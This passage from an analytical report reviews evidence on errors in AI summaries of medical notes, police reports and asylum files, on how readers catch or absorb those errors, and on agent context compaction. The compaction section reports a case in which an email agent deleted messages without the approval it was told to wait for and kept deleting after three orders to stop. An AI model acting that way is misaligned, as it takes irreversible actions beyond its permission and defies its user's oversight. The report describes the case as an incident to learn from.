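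The officer was present at the events and can correct the draft from memory, unlike an asylum official who takes over a colleague's case. But the draft may influence what the officer remembers. An officer who is unsure whether a suspect said "I hit him" or "I didn't hit him" may accept the draft's version, and a transcription error then becomes part of the officer's evidence as a witness.

The recording can reveal an error in the report, but not who introduced it. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, found that Draft One did not keep its original drafts. Without them, a court cannot tell whether a false sentence came from the software or the officer, and a police department cannot count how often its officers miss the software's mistakes. California passed a law that year requiring police to disclose the use of AI in a report and to keep the first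 draft for as long as the report itself.

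## Summaries of patient records and consultations

Medical researchers have graded errors in summaries by the harm each could do to a patient, which separates how often summaries are wrong from how much the errors matter. Such grading is still uncommon. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. The checklist quotes hallucination rates ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%.

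### Major and minor errors in consultation notes

The lowest of those rates matches the result of Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They used GPT-4 to turn transcripts of primary care consultations into clinical notes, in 18 experiments of 25 notes each. Two doctors checked whether the transcript supported every sentence of the note and whether the note included every relevant sentence of the transcript. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

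| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that hallucinations were much more likely than omissions to be major. But omissions were so common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A supplier that worked only on hallucinations would leave most of the major errors uncorrected.

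Of the hallucinations, 43% were fabrications and 30% reversed a relevant fact. For example, a note might record "no allergies" for a patient who had mentioned one. The researchers considered the reversals the most worrying. Most of the reversals were in the plan, which sets out what colleagues and patients should do next.

The team then combined the likelihood of each kind of major error with the severity of its possible consequences, using a scale adapted from medical-device safety that runs from inconvenience for one patient to the death of several. Combining the two is close to how the German regulator defines risk, so that definition can be applied to a summarizer. Grading notes one at a time can still miss patterns across many notes, such as the gender differences Rickman found in care records.

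### What changed when the instructions changed

The 18 experiments differed mainly in the instructions to the model and the steps it followed. These are three of the comparisons, each between two sets of 25 notes:

| Change | Hallucinations | Major omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Adding detailed rules on style and content | Major: 4 to 1 | 24 to 10 |
| Extracting a list of facts before writing the note | Major: 4 to 25 | 24 to 47 |
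| Refining the instructions for notes in a fixed data format | All: 4 to 3 | 61 to 0 |

The rules that helped were specific instructions to keep quantities, give the dose and frequency of every medicine, and note which symptoms the patient did not have. The less successful version of the prompt included the warning that "every decision you take is life or death". Several things changed at once, so the warning may not have mattered, but the result fits Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that a general request for accuracy can fail.

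Extracting the facts first made every kind of error more common, and the team rejected it. A hospital could buy two products that use the same model for the same purpose and get several times as many serious errors from one as from the other.

Asgari and colleagues give weak support for their claim that their best results were better than human error rates. They compared only the model's major errors with another study's count of one error and four omissions per human note, which included errors of every severity. Notes that clinicians wrote from the transcripts at the team's request had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. The team also developed and tested its instructions on the same small set of transcripts, which tends to make the final version look better than it is. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes clinical notes.

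### From sentences to consultations

A rate of 1.47% per sentence is hard to interpret without knowing how long the notes are. The study's figures allow a rough conversion to the number of notes with a serious error per 1,000 consultations:

- Major hallucinations per sentence: 84 ÷ 12,999 ≈ 0.65%
- Sentences per note: 12,999 ÷ 450 ≈ 29
- Chance of at least one major hallucination in a note: 1 − 0.9935²⁹ ≈ 17%

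That is about 170 notes per 1,000 with at least one major hallucination, assuming errors occur independently across sentences. If every major hallucination were in a different note, the figure would be 187. If they occurred two to a note, because some consultations are more confusing than others, it would be about 93. Including notes with major omissions, and assuming those are also independent, raises the estimate from 170 to about 560.

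These numbers describe unedited drafts from all the experiments, including those that failed. The rejected fact-extraction method produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations. The total also appears to include the 25 notes that clinicians wrote.

The best version had two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes, or at most 80 affected notes per 1,000. With so few notes, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 260 per 1,000. By the rule of three, the true rate of major omissions could still be as high as about 120 per 1,000.

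Even by the most favourable of these estimates, a practice with 1,000 consultations a month would have about ten notes with errors that could affect a patient's treatment, unless the doctor corrected them. Not all ten patients would necessarily be harmed, because a later conversation or test may expose the error.

### Discharge summaries by doctors and by models

A discharge summary tells a patient's regular doctor what happened in hospital and what to do next. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) is the most informative comparison because it graded errors in both the doctors' and the model's summaries. It covered 100 random hospital stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco. The model was GPT-4, according to NEJM Clinician. Two of 22 senior doctors reviewed the narrative part of each summary without knowing whether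 a doctor or the model had written it. They scored potential harm from 0 to 7, where 4 or more meant possible permanent harm.

| | Model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Average potential harm of an error | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Errors scoring 4 or more | 6 | 5 |
| Average potential harm of a whole summary | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Whole summaries scoring 4 or more | 1 | 0 |

The reviewers rated overall quality about the same and had no clear preference. They found the model's summaries more concise and coherent but less comprehensive.

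The model made 60% more errors, and they were just as harmful on average, so a whole summary carried more potential harm, though that harm was still low. The numbers of the gravest errors were almost equal, at six and five, but these counts are too small to rule out a substantial difference either way.

Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, compared more summaries but did not grade individual errors by harm. They collected 292 pairs from 16 departments of a Dutch teaching hospital. Each pair had one summary written by a doctor and an unedited one that GPT-4o generated through the hospital's records system. The model and the doctors both had a median total score of 14 out of 15. The model again scored lower on completeness and higher on conciseness, and correctness did not differ significantly.

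Both reviewers said they would trust 95.5% of the doctors' summaries for routine clinical use, but only 85.3% of the model's. Both said they would not trust nine of the model's summaries. The model's typical score equaled the doctors', but more of its summaries were poor, which matters more for safety than the quality of an average summary. The researchers note that the tool does not qualify as a medical device under European rules because it supports documentation, not diagnosis.

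Only 300 of the 1,065 patients who left the hospital that week had a finished letter from a doctor that the study could use, so the comparison was only with completed letters. Late or inadequate summaries can also lead to medication errors and readmissions, so an incomplete draft that arrives on time could sometimes be safer than a fuller letter that arrives late, though the study did not test this.

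Newer models still leave more out of patient records than doctors do. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning. GPT-5.1 omitted an average of 1.45 items per record and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp omitted 1.62, while doctors omitted 0.68. Doctors and models did not differ significantly on fabrication, with averages of 0.28 fabricated items per record for doctors and 0.24 and 0.26 for the models. On this evidence, omission is a stronger reason than fabrication to prefer a doctor's record.

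### Trials of AI scribes

The largest randomized trial of AI scribes to report safety events is *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). The researchers assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its competitor Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran for two months from November 2024 and covered 72,000 consultations, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

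Doctors given Nabla cut the time they spent on notes by 9.5% relative to the control group, while those given DAX cut it by 1.7%, which could easily be chance. Both groups reported improvements in burnout and workload, although the researchers want larger trials to confirm this. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the effect on visits where they used one may have been larger.

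The trial recorded one adverse event, which was mild, in about 15,000 visits where doctors used a scribe. This is some evidence that serious harm was not common, but it is weaker than it looks because an omission from a note may cause harm months later, or harm that nobody connects with the note. The researchers measured accuracy by asking the doctors, who said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", which cannot be converted into an error rate.

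*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) found a clearer time saving. Sixty-six practitioners at the University of Wisconsin's health system were randomly assigned to start using a scribe made by Abridge in one of three waves. They typically used it for 71% of their notes, and it saved them about 20 minutes of note-writing per eight-hour day. The share with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%. Consultant360 reported that professional fulfilment did not rise significantly.

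The scribe's notes also matched the diagnosis codes used for billing better than human notes did, scoring 6.9 out of 10 against 5.9 when professional coders set the standard. In a small set of interviews, patients described their clinicians as more attentive and the notes as more thorough. The notes scored 4.4 out of 5 for accuracy, but an AI model apparently did the scoring, which makes the result uncertain.

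Abridge could update the software at any time without notice, so the researchers checked every two weeks for sudden changes in documentation and usage. Most hospitals that buy a scribe probably don't run such checks, so they may not notice if the software has changed since they tested it.

Studies outside these trials point to similar savings. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a comparison of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, in which adopting a scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a pooled analysis that found a moderate reduction in workload, but the studies varied widely and most were of low quality. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that doctors in a pilot of AI-written discharge summaries had significantly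 less burnout, even though they saved only a modest amount of time. Less exhausted doctors may make fewer mistakes elsewhere, and counting errors in notes would miss that benefit.

### Two opposite results on note quality

Two studies that compared notes written by AI scribes and by people reached nearly opposite conclusions. One used recordings of five simulated visits in the health system for American veterans. Eleven AI scribes and 18 people wrote notes, and 30 raters scored them, according to HealthDay (2026). People scored higher in every case, though the difference was not significant in two cases with accented speech. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* reports that the gap was widest for a patient with back pain in a noisy room, where people averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI scribes 20.3. The AI scribes did especially badly on thoroughness, organization and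 usefulness, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026).

The other study, *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe*, compared a scribe's unedited notes with those that clinicians at Groote Schuur Hospital in South Africa wrote by hand at the time. The scribe's notes were better in 48 of 49 consultations and tied in the other. They averaged 4.9 out of 5, against 2.9 for the handwritten notes. Moderate to severe errors, including hallucinations and omissions, were at least five times as common in the handwritten notes.

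The conditions in which the human notes were written probably explain much of the difference. In the American study, as NEJM Clinician points out, the human note-takers also worked from recordings, so they could concentrate on writing. The South African clinicians had to examine and treat the patient as well. Their notes are the more realistic baseline for a busy clinic, but 49 consultations at one hospital cannot show how scribes compare with clinicians elsewhere. The American averages also don't show how well the best of the 11 tools performed. A hospital should compare a scribe with the notes its own staff write on an ordinary day, and include some consultations with background noise.

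### Clinical-trial summaries for three audiences

Summaries of research reach far more people than a patient's notes, so an overstated benefit could influence many prescriptions. *Faithful by Design* tested AI summaries of 200 completed trials of treatments for cancer, mental illness and type 2 diabetes. Three models summarized each trial for doctors, patients and payers, producing 1,800 summaries. One person annotated 51 of them, and the other results come from automatic scoring.

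The scorer, a small language model, estimated how likely each sentence was to follow from the trial's record, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was between 0.16 and 0.25, depending on which model wrote the summary. These low scores are not reliable enough to conclude that most sentences had little support, because they correlated only weakly with the annotator's overall ratings (0.30) and practically not at all with the ratings for unsupported claims (−0.06), the most common fault the annotator found.

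This also limits what the study can show about a remedy. Giving the models related research abstracts raised the average score by 0.0125. That change is statistically significant across 1,800 pairs of summaries, but it is very small, and the score does not detect the main problem. No audience consistently received more faithful summaries than another, though those for patients tended to contain slightly more unsupported claims, perhaps because plain language requires more rewording. The study did not grade errors by harm, so it cannot show whether they would have misled a patient or a doctor about anything important.

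### Errors that spread through the record

Most of the severity grades above assume that an error stays in one document. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that later notes, referrals, billing codes and other AI tools reuse what a signed note contains. If the note leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next doctor may not know that the patient mentioned it. If it gives a wrong dose, the next list of medicines may repeat it. Staff have long spread errors in the same way by copying and pasting. Sorin and Klang want researchers to follow errors from the consultation through to later care. Until someone does, a "minor" grade is only a reviewer's estimate, based on one note, of the harm an error will cause.

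Some hospitals have accepted some kinds of summarizing and rejected others within a single product. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool in Taiwan that used a language model to prepare notes for the next shift of nurses. In testing, it sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. The developers tightened the instructions and required a nurse to confirm every note, but still considered the risk clinically unacceptable. They stopped using the model to organise vital signs and displayed the original readings instead. They kept it for condensing the text of radiology and examination reports, where it seemed more reliable.

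## Whether readers notice the errors

The developers of the nursing tool in Taiwan considered invented temperatures unacceptable even with a nurse's confirmation. Most organisations trust the reviewer more. NHS England, the Home Office and the guidance for English judges all rely on a person to catch the summarizer's errors. That person can compare the summary with the source or with their own memory of events. Experiments from 2026 suggest that memory is a poor check and that the source is a good one if the reader opens it.

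### Checking from memory

A doctor who signs a scribe's note was in the consultation, and a police officer who edits a drafted report was at the scene, so both can check the text from memory. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested how well people remember an event after reading a faulty summary of it.

They first examined what AI systems write, using two 25-second animated clips in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. The junction has a stop sign in one clip and a yield sign, the American equivalent of "give way", in the other. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarized each clip five times, with instructions to be factual and neutral and to write at least 300 words.

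Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the fullest account of the method, reports seven to 21 mistakes per summary. In 60% of the summaries, the systems added things the clips did not show, such as extra vehicles.

These results probably have more to do with video than with summarizing. The same Gemini model had the lowest hallucination rate on Vectara's harder test of text summaries in 2025. Two short animations and one prompt are also too small a sample to estimate an error rate for video tools in general.

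The memory experiment is more relevant to text. Participants watched one of the clips, came back 24 to 48 hours later, read a summary of it and answered 12 two-option questions. The researchers had edited AI-written summaries so that some named the wrong sign. Among the 328 people who passed the attention checks, those who read an accurate summary identified the sign correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who read a misleading one, which is worse than guessing. Participants still remembered the clip in general, since 96.6% knew whether it took place by day or at night.

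A simple model shows how many people followed the text. Suppose some participants choose whichever sign the summary names, and the rest answer independently of it. The independent answers should be right equally often in both groups, so the gap between the groups comes entirely from the followers:

83.6% − 44.8% = 38.8%

On this model, about four in ten readers got their idea of the sign from the summary. Some may have remembered the sign correctly until they read the summary, while others may never have noticed it. Either way, they would have approved a false statement about something they had watched.

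The researchers told some participants that AI had written the summary and others that a person had. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), this did not affect how often people accepted the error, and neither did their trust in AI or their familiarity with it. Labels like those the EU's transparency rules require may be useful for other reasons, but this is evidence that they do not help readers resist a plausible mistake.

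It also means a human author's mistake would have done the same damage. Psychologists have known about the effect since the 1970s, when Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues misled people about a stop sign in a series of slides. The case for treating AI summaries differently must therefore depend on how many there are and how often they are wrong.

Errors were harder to notice in the experiment than they are in some workplaces. Sim and colleagues didn't ask participants to look for errors, and nothing depended on their answers. Many doctors also review a note minutes after the consultation, when they remember more. Loftus's team found that misleading information did less harm immediately after the event than just before the memory test, which is a reason to review notes straight away. The planted error was also a changed detail rather than an omission. A witness would surely notice if a summary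 left out the collision, but a reader might not notice that a medical note left out a remark about breathlessness.

### Whether readers open the source

Someone who was not present can check a summary only against its source. Wang and colleagues used product reviews to study what happens when people read both. They asked 278 American adults to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, participants read the description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews themselves, in one order or the other. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step.

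The researchers rewrote Amazon's own summaries to give each product a positive and a negative version, so the summary sometimes contradicted the reviews. The table shows how far an average participant's attitude moved in the direction of the summary, in points on the scale, as calculated from the study's regression results:

| Summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
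| Negative | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Positive | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The reviews, by contrast, had about the same influence whether they came before or after the summary. When the reviews and the summary disagreed, participants moved more towards the reviews. This is good evidence that access to the source makes a summary safer, because people who read the underlying text largely corrected their first impression.

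The participants were worse at judging what had influenced them. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, but it had the greater effect on their ratings in 27% to 28%. Wang and colleagues conclude that warnings urging scepticism may not work, since the participants already said they discounted the summaries.

The rewritten summaries were more extreme than Amazon's usual ones, which probably exaggerated their effect. The experiment showed every participant the four reviews, which take perhaps a minute to read. On most websites, the summary comes first and the reader has to choose to read further.

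Few readers notice the errors. A 2025 Pew Research Center analysis by Chapekis and Lieb, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that Google users clicked on a search result in 8% of visits when the page had an AI summary, compared with 15% when it did not. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. Google may show summaries mainly for questions that need no further reading, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference. One in four ChatGPT users say they click on links, which is far more than 1%, but people tend to overstate how carefully they read.

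Readers who stop at the summary may still be better off than with no summary. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, found that people who read AI-written summaries of historical events scored higher on knowledge tests than people who read experts' blog posts or Wikipedia articles. As in the memory experiment, knowing that AI had written the text made no difference.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes seven in which more than 10,000 participants used a chatbot or an ordinary web search to learn about subjects such as gardening and health. Those who used the chatbot learned faster but remembered fewer concrete facts, and other people rated the advice they later wrote as less trustworthy. The two results are compatible if summaries are better for learning a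 few main points but worse for learning the details, which readers need in order to notice that a summary is wrong.

### Automation bias and professional reviewers

Professionals have more reason than shoppers to check a summary, and they usually have the source file. But they are also susceptible to automation bias, which can lead them to accept a hallucinated statement or overlook a problem that the summary omits.

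The bias does not require laziness. Suppose a proper check takes 20 minutes and one summary in 100 contains a serious error. A reviewer who finds every error will spend

20 minutes × 100 = 2,000 minutes

or about 33 hours for each one. Someone with a queue of cases will reasonably conclude that the time is better spent elsewhere.

Staff may check summaries less carefully when the summarizer is more accurate. If 5% of summaries contain an error and staff catch 80% of the errors, 1% of summaries remain wrong. If a better model halves the error rate to 2.5%, but staff check less carefully and catch only 60%, 1% still remain wrong. The supplier's tests would show a large improvement, but the people the files are about would not benefit.

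No published study appears to have measured what share of errors professionals catch when they review AI summaries in their normal work. This is the most important gap in the evidence for rating summarization low-risk, because every argument that relies on human review assumes that the share is high. The indirect evidence is discouraging. Zhang and colleagues found unsupported sentences in many summaries that annotators had labelled faithful, even though those annotators were looking for such errors and had no caseload to get through.

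Organisations often do not make such measurements. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a study of AI that interprets police video, notes that two American police departments routinely analysed body-camera audio with a system whose accuracy nobody had assessed. The study treats the output of such systems as material for human review and says it needs testing under the conditions in which officers will use it.

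An office could measure its own catch rate by planting errors. It would insert one known error into each of 50 summaries of closed files, mix these with ordinary summaries and give them all to staff as normal work. If staff corrected 30 of the 50, the best estimate of the catch rate would be 60%, with a plausible range of 46% to 72%. Half of the planted errors should be omissions, because a test that uses only false statements will overstate the catch rate. The office should tell staff that it runs such tests, but not when.

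### What a full check costs

The time a summary saves depends on how the reader checks it:

time saved = time to read the source − time to read the summary − time spent checking

A file might take an hour to read and its summary five minutes. If the summary makes 20 claims, a reader with the right links can check each one in a minute.

| How the reader checks | Average minutes per file | Minutes saved | What can get through |
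|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5 | 55 | Any error |
| Reads one file in 10 in full | 11 | 49 | Any error in the other nine |
| Follows a link for every claim | 25 | 35 | Omissions, and some slant |
| Reads every file in full | 65 | −5 | Only what the reader overlooks |

A complete check means reading the whole file, so it takes longer than working without the summary unless knowing the outline speeds up the reading. If the summary cut the reading time by a third, the full check would take 45 minutes in total and save 15. The tool would then be useful as a guide to the file, and the office should plan to save 15 minutes instead of 55.

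Checking one file in 10 takes little work and gives an estimate of the error rate, but it leaves most files unchecked, as with the Home Office's asylum summaries since the launch.

The calculation changes when many people read the same summary. With n readers, reading the source takes 60n minutes in total. If one editor spends 65 minutes checking the summary and each reader then spends five minutes reading it, the total is 65 + 5n, which is lower once there are two readers. Having an editor check every summary in full therefore saves time at a newspaper, but not at a benefits office where one official reads each summary once. Full human review takes the least time per reader for public texts and the most for files about individuals, where an error can deprive someone of an income or a place of safety.

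### Which aids help

The most common proposal is to link each claim to the passage behind it. Links make hallucinations much easier to find, an assumption used in the third row of the table. Some officials in the asylum pilot wanted links, which their summaries lacked. Wang and colleagues also recommend them but did not test them. The evidence from search engines suggests that few readers will follow the links unless their work requires it.

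**Showing the source first** has better experimental support, because the summary influenced participants much less when they had already read the reviews. Reading the source removes most of the time saving, but this order suits a judge or doctor who wants to know whether they have missed anything.

Making people think before they accept an answer has worked for other AI tools. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made decisions more accurate. In another experiment, on estimating house prices, showing the model's confidence helped people adjust their trust. Each of those tasks has one correct answer, whereas a summary makes many claims and its worst fault may be an omission.

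The most promising aid for catching omissions is a list of required facts, like the one suggested earlier for care records. The reviewer can search the source for each item, which is quicker than reading all of it, but the list won't help with an unusual fact that nobody thought to put on it.

### Summaries that no person reads

AI agents, which use tools such as a code editor or an email account to work through a task in many steps, write summaries for their own use. The language model behind an agent can read only a limited amount of text at once, and the record of the agent's instructions, actions and results grows with every step. When the record gets too long, the software has the model summarize it and replaces it with the summary. Developers call this context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that the vast majority of popular agents do this.

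Compaction begins when the record reaches a set fraction of the model's limit, as *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes. With a limit of 200,000 tokens and a fraction of 0.8, for example, it would start at 160,000. From then on, *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) explains, the summary is the agent's only record of the steps it covers, and it also serves as raw material for the next summary:

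new summary = C(previous summary, everything since then)

Here C stands for the summarizing step, which cannot recover an instruction that the previous summary left out. An official who doubts a summary can check it against the file, but the agent may not have the file.

The developers of these tools know about the risk. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces Codex's summary prompt, which tells the model to include constraints and user preferences.

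Instructions still disappear when an agent's context is compacted. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), about one of three rules was missing on average after the first compaction, and about two were missing after the tenth. If each compaction had removed a third of the remaining rules, fewer than 2% would have survived all ten, but about a third did. Most of the loss therefore happens early, and a rule that survives the first compaction has a fair chance of lasting.

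The researchers also examined records of real people working with coding agents. Compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The missing warning in the sleeping-tablet example was the same kind of omission.

Standard tests of agents mostly fail to detect the problem. They set a fixed goal, have no user adding instructions along the way, and let the agent recover lost details by rereading its own files. But a user's request not to touch something may exist only in the conversation. Saving the full record to a file before each compaction did not consistently improve performance on the tests.

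The best-known case of a lost instruction happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI division, in February 2026. She had connected OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer, to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. By her account, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, this had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction to wait.

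The agent then began deleting old messages. Yue told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm, but it kept running commands to delete them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records the case, based on her report.

Her explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have confirmed it from the agent's logs. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted the instructions she could find telling the agent to be proactive, but might have missed some. The loss of her instruction during compaction may explain why the deletions started, but it does not readily explain why the agent ignored three orders to stop, which were recent and should still have been in the conversation.

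The software never showed the faulty summary to a reviewer, so no reviewer could have caught it. Yue learned of the omission from its effects. An organisation that sorts its AI tools by task would probably not list this summary either, since it is an internal step of an email assistant.

Developers can protect some instructions by keeping them out of the summary. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* describes a design that never compresses the agent's standing instructions or the original task. A second step can delete entries from the summary but cannot rewrite them or add new ones, so it cannot invent anything, but it also cannot restore what the first step left out. A rule that the user types halfway through the work can still be lost unless the software copies it into the protected part. For actions that are hard to undo, withholding permission is safer, because an agent without permission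 to delete email cannot delete any, whatever its summary leaves out.

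## Comparing expected harm with the assigned tier

One formula can combine the error rates, catch rates and consequences found in newsrooms, asylum offices and hospitals:

expected harm = number of summaries × share with an error × share of errors that matter × share not caught × severity

An error matters if it would change what the reader does. Severity is the average harm from missed errors that matter, counting the harm as zero when a later check or luck prevents it.

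The formula is a version of expected risk, which Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) define in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* as the probability of each harmful event times its severity, added up over all events. They point out that severity has no natural unit. Courts award money for some violations of rights. For example, an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the European Commission had unlawfully sent abroad. But money is a poor measure of damage to free expression or the rule of law. Regulators can instead rank harms from mild to grave. With a ranking, they can tell that one error is worse than another, but they can't multiply a rank by a number of summaries, so someone has to choose numbers for severity before they can compare total harm.

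The estimates below measure harm in points. One point is roughly the harm of an hour of wasted work, 10 points the harm of a few days of mild illness, and 1,000 points the harm of many months of serious hardship. Other people could reasonably choose different values.

### Estimates for four uses

Each column describes one imaginary product over a year. Figures in bold come from measurements, and the rest are assumptions.

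| Input | Meeting notes | News assistant | Patient record | Asylum file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 million | 50,000 |
| Share with an error | 10% | **15%** | **8%** (only errors that matter) | **15%** |
| Share of errors that matter | 5% | 1% | Included above | 10% |
| Share not caught | 50% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Severity in points | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| People affected | 1 million | 16 million | 2.5 million | 50,000 |

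The people affected are the staff who use the meeting notes, the readers of the news, the patients and the asylum applicants.

Only three inputs are measurements, and none fits perfectly. The news figure is the share of answers that seriously misrepresented a broadcaster's content in 2025, when the assistants ran on older models. The patient figure is based on two faulty notes out of 25. The asylum figure is the share of sampled summaries that failed a specialist's second review, which is not quite the same as containing an error.

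The size of the news assistant is based on ChatGPT, whose search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). If a tenth of them ask about the news slightly more than once a week, they would get about a billion answers a year.

| Use | Missed errors that matter | Total harm in points | Harm per person in points | Position under the EU AI Act |
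|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient record | 400,000 | 4 million | 1.6 | Not high-risk, unless it is a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| News assistant | 1.35 million | 1.35 million | 0.08 | Not high-risk |
| Asylum file | 375 | 375,000 | 7.5 | Exempt in the draft guidelines if the summary is neutral |
| Meeting notes | 250,000 | 250,000 | 0.25 | Not high-risk |

The patient record causes the most harm in total, and the asylum file causes the most per person. The news assistant is second in total but last per person, because its harm consists of a few wasted minutes for each of 16 million people.

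The EU's classes match neither ranking, because all four products can stay out of the high-risk class. Harm per person is about 90 times as high for the asylum file as for the news assistant.

A low tier could still be right for all four if high-risk systems typically do far more harm. Suppose a high-risk tool ranks CVs, and each wrongful rejection does 100 points of harm to the applicant. The tool would have to wrongly reject 7.5% of applicants to do as much harm per person as the asylum summarizer. Some CV tools may be that bad, but the asylum summarizer's expected harm would still be within the range for such tools.

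### Changing the assumptions

Most of the inputs are guesses, so each row below changes one part of the estimate to show which results still hold.

| Change | Order by total harm | Order by harm per person |
|---|---|---|
| None | Patient, news, asylum, meetings | Asylum, patient, meetings, news |
| An asylum error costs 10,000 points | Patient, asylum, news, meetings | Asylum, patient, meetings, news |
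| Only 0.1% of news errors matter | Patient, asylum, meetings, news | Asylum, patient, meetings, news |
| Officials miss 5% of asylum errors, not 50% | Patient, news, meetings, asylum | Patient, asylum, meetings, news |
| One patient harmed per 15,000 notes | News, asylum, meetings, patient | Asylum, meetings, news, patient |

Each of the four products ranks last for total harm in at least one row, so any claim that one of them does more harm overall than another is unreliable.

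The ranking by expected harm per person is more stable. The asylum file ranks above the news assistant and the meeting notes in every row, and reversing this would take two tenfold mistakes in the same direction.

The position of the patient record is the least certain. The last row uses the randomized trial of AI scribes that recorded one mild adverse event in about 15,000 visits. At that rate, 10 million notes would harm 667 patients, for a total of 6,670 points instead of 4 million. The estimates differ by a factor of 600 because the larger one assumes that half of all serious errors get past the doctor and do some harm on average, while the smaller one includes only harm that someone noticed during the two-month trial and linked to the scribe. The true figure probably lies between them, but the range is too wide to determine the tier.

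The formula also multiplies averages, which can hide the worst combinations. Suppose half of all asylum applicants speak through an interpreter. Their summaries have errors in 25% of cases and officials catch a quarter of these, while the other applicants' summaries have errors in 5% of cases and officials catch three-quarters. The averages are a 15% error rate and a 50% catch rate, which suggests that 7.5% of summaries contain a missed error. The correct figure is

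0.5 × 25% × 75% + 0.5 × 5% × 25% = 10%

and nearly all of those errors affect the applicants who used an interpreter.

### Errors people would make without the tool

The harm a summarizer adds is the harm that occurs with it minus the harm that would occur without it. Subtracting this baseline matters most where human work is already unreliable.

For asylum files, 375 missed errors in 50,000 cases would make 0.75% of decisions wrong. Before the tool was in general use, inspectors rated 6% of sampled decisions as probably wrong. If nothing else changed, the tool would raise that rate to 6.75%. But if the time it saved helped officials avoid one in eight of the mistakes they already make, the tool would do no net harm.

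For patient records, the added harm depends on which human notes serve as the baseline. In the comparison of hospital discharge summaries, reviewers gave the model's summaries an average potential harm score of 0.84 and the doctors' 0.36. At that ratio, 2.3 million of the 4 million points are added harm. In the South African clinic, however, serious errors were at least five times as common in handwritten notes as in the scribe's. At that rate, handwritten notes would have caused at least 20 million points of harm, so the scribe prevents at least 16 million.

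The news assistant could also help or harm. In NPR's propaganda test, chatbots did better than ordinary search links, while AI search summaries did worse. Many meetings would have no notes without a summarizer, so a tool that sometimes records the wrong decision may still be better than relying on memory.

A summarizer that prevents more harm than it causes may still belong in a high tier. The duties in that tier exist to reduce the remaining errors, and the patients or applicants harmed by those errors may not be the ones who benefit from the summarizer.

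### The case for sorting by task

For most summarizers, measuring the error rate takes more time than the errors waste. On the estimates above, errors in meeting notes waste about 250 hours a year at a company with 1,000 employees. A sound audit might require two raters to spend half an hour each on every one of 300 summaries, which is 300 hours. The company would lose time even if the audit led to the removal of every error. A rule that puts meeting summarizers in the lowest tier without testing them is therefore right, and the same reasoning probably covers most summarizing at work.

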